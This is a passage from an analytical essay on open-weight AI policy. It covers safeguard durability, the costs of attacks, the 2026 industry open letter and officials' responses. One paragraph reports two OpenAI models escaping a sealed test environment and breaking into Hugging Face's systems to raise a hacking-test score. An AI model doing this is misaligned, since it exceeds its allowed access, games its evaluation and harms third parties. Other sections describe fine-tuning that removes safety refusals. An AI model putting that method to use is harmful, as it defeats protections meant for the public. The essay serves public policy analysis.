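- at 1.4-fold a year, $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000

The first figure is about 3,700 times the $200 for Deep Ignorance, and the second is about 140 times. Even $10,000 is a modest barrier, since anyone who can pay for a laboratory to make a biological weapon can probably afford it.

The $200 figure is for a model with about 7 billion weights, and the models that matter most are much larger. A simple way to extend it to them is the formula C = C₀(N/N₀)ᵏ, where C₀ is the known cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with N₀ weights, C is the cost on a model with N weights, and k describes how fast the cost grows. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2. One would expect k to be 1 if the number of steps stayed the same, because the cost of each step is roughly proportional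 to the number of weights.

The table shows the k that a safeguard would need to meet the three-year target, for different starting costs at 7 billion weights.

| Cost at 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights, costs falling 1.4-fold a year | 70 billion, 4.2-fold | 700 billion, 1.4-fold | 700 billion, 4.2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
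| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of k for any durable safeguard. It could easily be below 1, since larger models learn from fewer examples and can fill gaps using what they know about related subjects. At $200, then, filtering would probably miss the target at every size in the table. At $10,000, which is possible if the training text is as expensive as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, filtering might meet it for a very large model.

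No safeguard can make misusing a model cost more than training an equivalent one without the safeguard, because an attacker would then do that instead. Tamirisa and colleagues assume this limit, and Sophon's designers aimed to reach it. The practical limit may be lower, because an attacker needs only the dangerous part of what the developer taught the model. The limit also falls as training gets cheaper. If costs fell 4.2-fold a year, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years. At 1.4-fold a year, that would take about 14 years. Even a perfect safeguard would therefore only delay misuse, though falling costs would eventually put the same ability within attackers' reach if nobody had released the model.

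### How far "nothing can fix this" holds

The weak reading of Mowshowitz's claim, that no existing method keeps an open-weight model safe against a determined attacker, has held up well. Longer training defeated Sophon, and simple attacks defeated TAR. Deep Ignorance comes closest to an exception, but only for one body of specialised knowledge, in small models, and against an attacker who does not supply the documents that were filtered out of the training data.

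The strong reading is also right if taken literally. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and they hope only to make the work "sufficiently onerous". That standard is more useful, and the experiments do not show that it is impossible to meet. Resistance rose from hundreds of fine-tuning steps to at least 10,000 when researchers stopped trying to hide knowledge in the model and instead left it out of the training data. Nobody has yet shown how far that approach can go in a large model. Mowshowitz's 2026 claim that such safeguards are "not possible" therefore goes further than the evidence supports where the danger lies in specialised biology.

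Mowshowitz's claim is stronger for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a developer can't remove what attackers need without also hurting defenders. He also expects capable models to work out what they were never taught. Casper and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems and cite research in which models inferred knowledge from its component parts in their training data. None of these methods addresses his argument about competition, since a model that knows no virology can still take over decisions from people.

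## The 2026 open letter and the case for open weights

In the summer of 2026, much of the technology industry publicly supported open-weight models, which Mowshowitz had argued against since 2023. On 24 July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging the US government not to restrict them. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face.

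According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models. Officials in Washington were already discussing limits. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favours open models, warned on 12 July that the White House was considering an executive order, probably covering Chinese models and government use. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), he predicted that the government would later ban or delay any open model well above the level of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and called for a coalition to resist.

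Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open models are cheaper, encourage competition and let customers keep control of their data. On safety, they concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The letter offers no measurements to support these claims.

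Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz thought the two companies gave up nothing by signing. He also pointed out that many signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications that go with models, so they profit when models are cheap. Anthropic profits when customers pay for closed models, so neither side's commercial interest shows who is right.

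### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not its weights are open, and use it for conquest or repression.

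His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. Here he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, for much the same reasons as Mowshowitz. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use open models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather keep advanced chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model) and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

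Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claims about safeguards and defenders. He thought open release was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine programme takes years.

Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails his safety test. If its developer may not publish it, his proposal amounts to a ban on open models above some level of ability, at least until somebody invents a safeguard that lasts. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, called the statement ambiguous. Amodei had praised open models without dangerous capabilities when the industry expected open models to acquire dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

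### Mowshowitz's answer

Mowshowitz responded a few days later in *AI #179 Part 2*. He presented his heading as a fact and treated whether to release weights as a separate question, on which people who accept that fact can disagree. By that reasoning, a company could agree that open weights are unsafe and still sign the letter. He also corrected an ally, an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who had said that nobody could consistently expect human-level AI and support open source. Mowshowitz replied that a person could support openness up to some threshold, which he had once expected to be lower.

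He predicted that open models would probably match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos within a year. Since he thinks nobody can make such a model safe, he concluded that either defenders would repair enough software in time or society would have to absorb the damage. He expected some of each, and expected the same to happen with the next generation of models.

In the longer term, he thinks that if sufficiently advanced models are available to everyone, either humans will lose control or some people will keep it by monitoring what everyone else does with computers. At best this would mean "some portion of a panopticon", and at worst a dictatorship. He thinks smaller disasters would probably come first and give governments a chance to react, but he doubts they would act before people got hurt.

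The prediction about hacking nearly came true within two months, when GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos in Anthropic's test of browser attacks. Other tests show a wider gap between open and closed models. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, said that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. There is no comparable evidence for the forecast about surveillance, which assumes that milder measures would fail.

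### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss study

The case for restricting open models is weak if they add little to what criminals can already do. In his post on Llama 3.1, Mowshowitz quoted a 2024 exchange in which someone asked whether open release had yet had any serious bad consequences. Jeffrey Ladish answered that most attackers who used AI had used GPT-4, because it was the better model. On Ladish's account, the marginal risk was small because open models were behind, so it would grow as they caught up.

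In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the kind of test that Mowshowitz had wanted Meta to run on Llama 3.1. They simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

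For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at correcting protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's r1 with browsing.

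The hacking results were weaker. Training on 264 practice challenges made little difference, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which the hacking training did not fix.

OpenAI rates a model "High" risk in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the same about the altered gpt-oss.

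The study probably overstates what gpt-oss added to the existing open models, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training. Its estimate of the absolute danger is less reliable. The researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might do better. The comparison with o3 is also reassuring only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a perhaps 35 per cent chance that o3 could substantially help amateurs make such weapons if testers drew out its full abilities.

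The paper also helps explain why data filtering failed in gpt-oss. OpenAI had reused an earlier filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, with no visible effect on the model's knowledge of biology. This filtering was much milder than that in *Deep Ignorance*, so its failure is weak evidence against the stricter method.

Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes the test while the total danger keeps rising. They wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well, and expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

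### What researchers gain

Open weights let researchers outside AI companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it however they like. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defended Llama 2 for this reason. Mowshowitz partly agreed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Critch also welcomed Llama 3.1, but warned that the day was approaching when releasing a frontier model would be irresponsible.

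The experiments on removing safety tuning support Critch's argument. Lermen, Volkov and Tamirisa all worked with weights that Meta had published, and without those weights researchers would know much less about how weak the safeguards are. But their models had at most 70 billion weights. A commenter on Greenblatt's post found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's much larger v3 and r1, and said that these researchers mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion weights. If so, developers could keep their most dangerous models closed with little loss to research, though the commenter expected large open models to become more useful as the tools for handling them improved.

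Mowshowitz favours an alternative proposed by the researcher Neil Chowdhury and others, in which developers would give selected researchers full access to a model's internals without posting the weights online. The weights might still leak, as the first Llama's did. The developer would also decide who gets access, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to criticise that developer.

### Attackers and defenders

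An incident that same month illustrated the signatories' claim about defenders. Two closed OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for information that would improve their score on a hacking test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help contain the attack, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) contrasted this use of an open model against an attack by closed ones with the government's plans.

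One incident can't establish who benefits more overall. Mark Zuckerberg made the general case in his 2024 manifesto for open source, published alongside Llama 3.1. Mowshowitz summarises Zuckerberg's argument as saying that if everyone has similar models, large institutions with more computing power can hold off small attackers, much as Meta protects its own social networks. Mowshowitz replied that Meta succeeds because its tools are better than its attackers' tools, and that open release gives this advantage away. But he supports helping defenders directly, and welcomed an alliance that Nvidia and other companies launched in 2026 to build security tools.

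Attackers have adopted open models. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle, covered findings by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but said that DeepSeek's were popular because they perform well and are easy to customise. A month earlier, Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who had used DeepSeek's models against Asian organisations.

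It is harder to say how much of this harm comes from openness. The doubling does not show that AI caused the increase. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, so attackers can use them without downloading the weights. Hackers who work for the Chinese state could probably get a capable Chinese model even if its developer kept it closed. Misuse by people without state backing would be better evidence for Mowshowitz's claim.

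### Concentration of power

Other advocates care less about whether openness prevents attacks than about who will control AI without it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that strict licensing would leave the most powerful models to a few companies and governments, which could then dominate everybody else. The 2026 letter likewise warns against leaving critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Zuckerberg returned to the theme that summer in the Wall Street Journal, calling access the "defining question".

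Mowshowitz also fears tyranny, but expects it to come from governments trying to police everyone who might run a dangerous model. He therefore thinks withholding a dangerous model would have "kept everyone a lot more free". This is a serious reply only for models dangerous enough to provoke such policing. For weaker models Howard's worry stands, and a government that can control a few developers may abuse that power.

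Zuckerberg also argued in 2024 that secrecy was futile because China would steal closed models anyway. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, objected that a thief keeps stolen weights secret, while a release makes them available to everyone. He added that weights are easier to guard than ideas or code because a file of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to steal unnoticed.

### The cost of running a model

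In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, Lambert argues that an attacker needs more than the weights, including software that lets the model use tools effectively and the computing power to run it. He guesses that a model on the scale of Mythos might have eight trillion weights and need around 100 high-end chips, at a cost of about $10,000 a day. Many more people can download such a model than can run it, so in his view a release would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

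Lambert stressed that these were rough guesses. Even if they are right, $10,000 a day is too expensive for the teenager but not for a criminal gang or a government, which might need the model for only a few days. Attackers can also rent a model, as a startup was selling an altered GLM-5.3 within days of its release. In his post, Lambert called a delay of six to 18 months between closed and open models a "total blessing". Less than five months later, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at writing attacks.

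He conceded that hacking might be a red line beyond which releasing a model becomes "morally grey". His case against a ban rests more on doubts that it would work. He argued in July that if the United States bans a model and China does not, attackers can still get it easily and only law-abiding users go without. He thought that only a global agreement could set a ceiling, and that such an agreement was far off. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, though he is more hopeful that China would cooperate over biological weapons.

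### Accepting some harm

Greenblatt accepts that open weights can be deadly but doubts that people worried about AI should campaign against them. Writing after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, he considered open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that they would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a huge disaster. He estimates that Covid-19 killed about 30 million people, so an added 0.3 per cent chance per year of a pandemic on that scale would produce roughly his total. He puts the increase at "somewhat more than 0.1%", and exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 expected deaths a year.

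Greenblatt weighs this against the risk that AI systems take control from humans, which he puts at about 30 per cent. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open models would offset one year of those 100,000 deaths if they reduced this larger toll by one part in 16,000. He thinks they probably do, by helping safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. The argument depends on whether open models reduce the toll at all on balance, because they also help outsiders build more capable AI, which he counts as a probable harm.

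He would change his mind about models that could make AI research about 1.5 times faster, copy themselves and survive without human help, or speed up the design of new biological weapons. He also wants precautions in the meantime. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and he thinks strict checks on who orders synthetic DNA could remove most of it at this level of ability. These checks would work even if a model's safeguards were removed, and they require much less surveillance than Mowshowitz foresees.

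Alexander is neutral about open weights for a more political reason. He expects them to prove unsustainable, but thinks governments ignore approaching dangers and then react strongly after the first small disaster. He reasons that AI should make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so an attack that kills a few people would lead to a ban before an attack could kill millions. He argues that campaigning now would fail and use up political goodwill, and that openness deserves a chance because it may keep people from depending on a few companies for everything. He reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quiet too.

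He acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small warning might never come. Another weakness of his plan is that, as Mowshowitz points out, released weights can't be recalled. A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases, but the model that caused it would remain on people's computers. The plan works only if that model can't do something much worse.

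In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines rejects indiscriminate release and proposes deciding model by model whether to publish, based on safety tests and on how well the surrounding ecosystem can cope. This resembles Amodei's position, though Thinking Machines is looking for a way to publish powerful models.

### Policy since August 2026

American policy has so far placed the fewest demands on open models, the ones that worry Mowshowitz most. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models", 2026), the framework asks developers to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The government might review open models later if their abilities jump. The AI Kill Switch Act, which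 two members of Congress introduced that summer, would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. Mowshowitz supported the bill but noted that nobody can build such a switch into open weights and that the bill in effect exempts them.

By late November the government had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), another Reuters report on AsiaOne, described a plan to make American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without banning them, but it was unclear how much support the plan had. Two Republican committee chairs were also investigating companies that use Chinese models, including Airbnb and DoorDash, which had signed the open letter. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace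 for AI models, were all Chinese.

A disclosure rule might make American businesses less dependent on China, but it would not hinder anyone who downloads a model to attack them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Amodei's chip proposal follows the same logic, since it would slow the training of powerful models in China before anyone has weights to publish.
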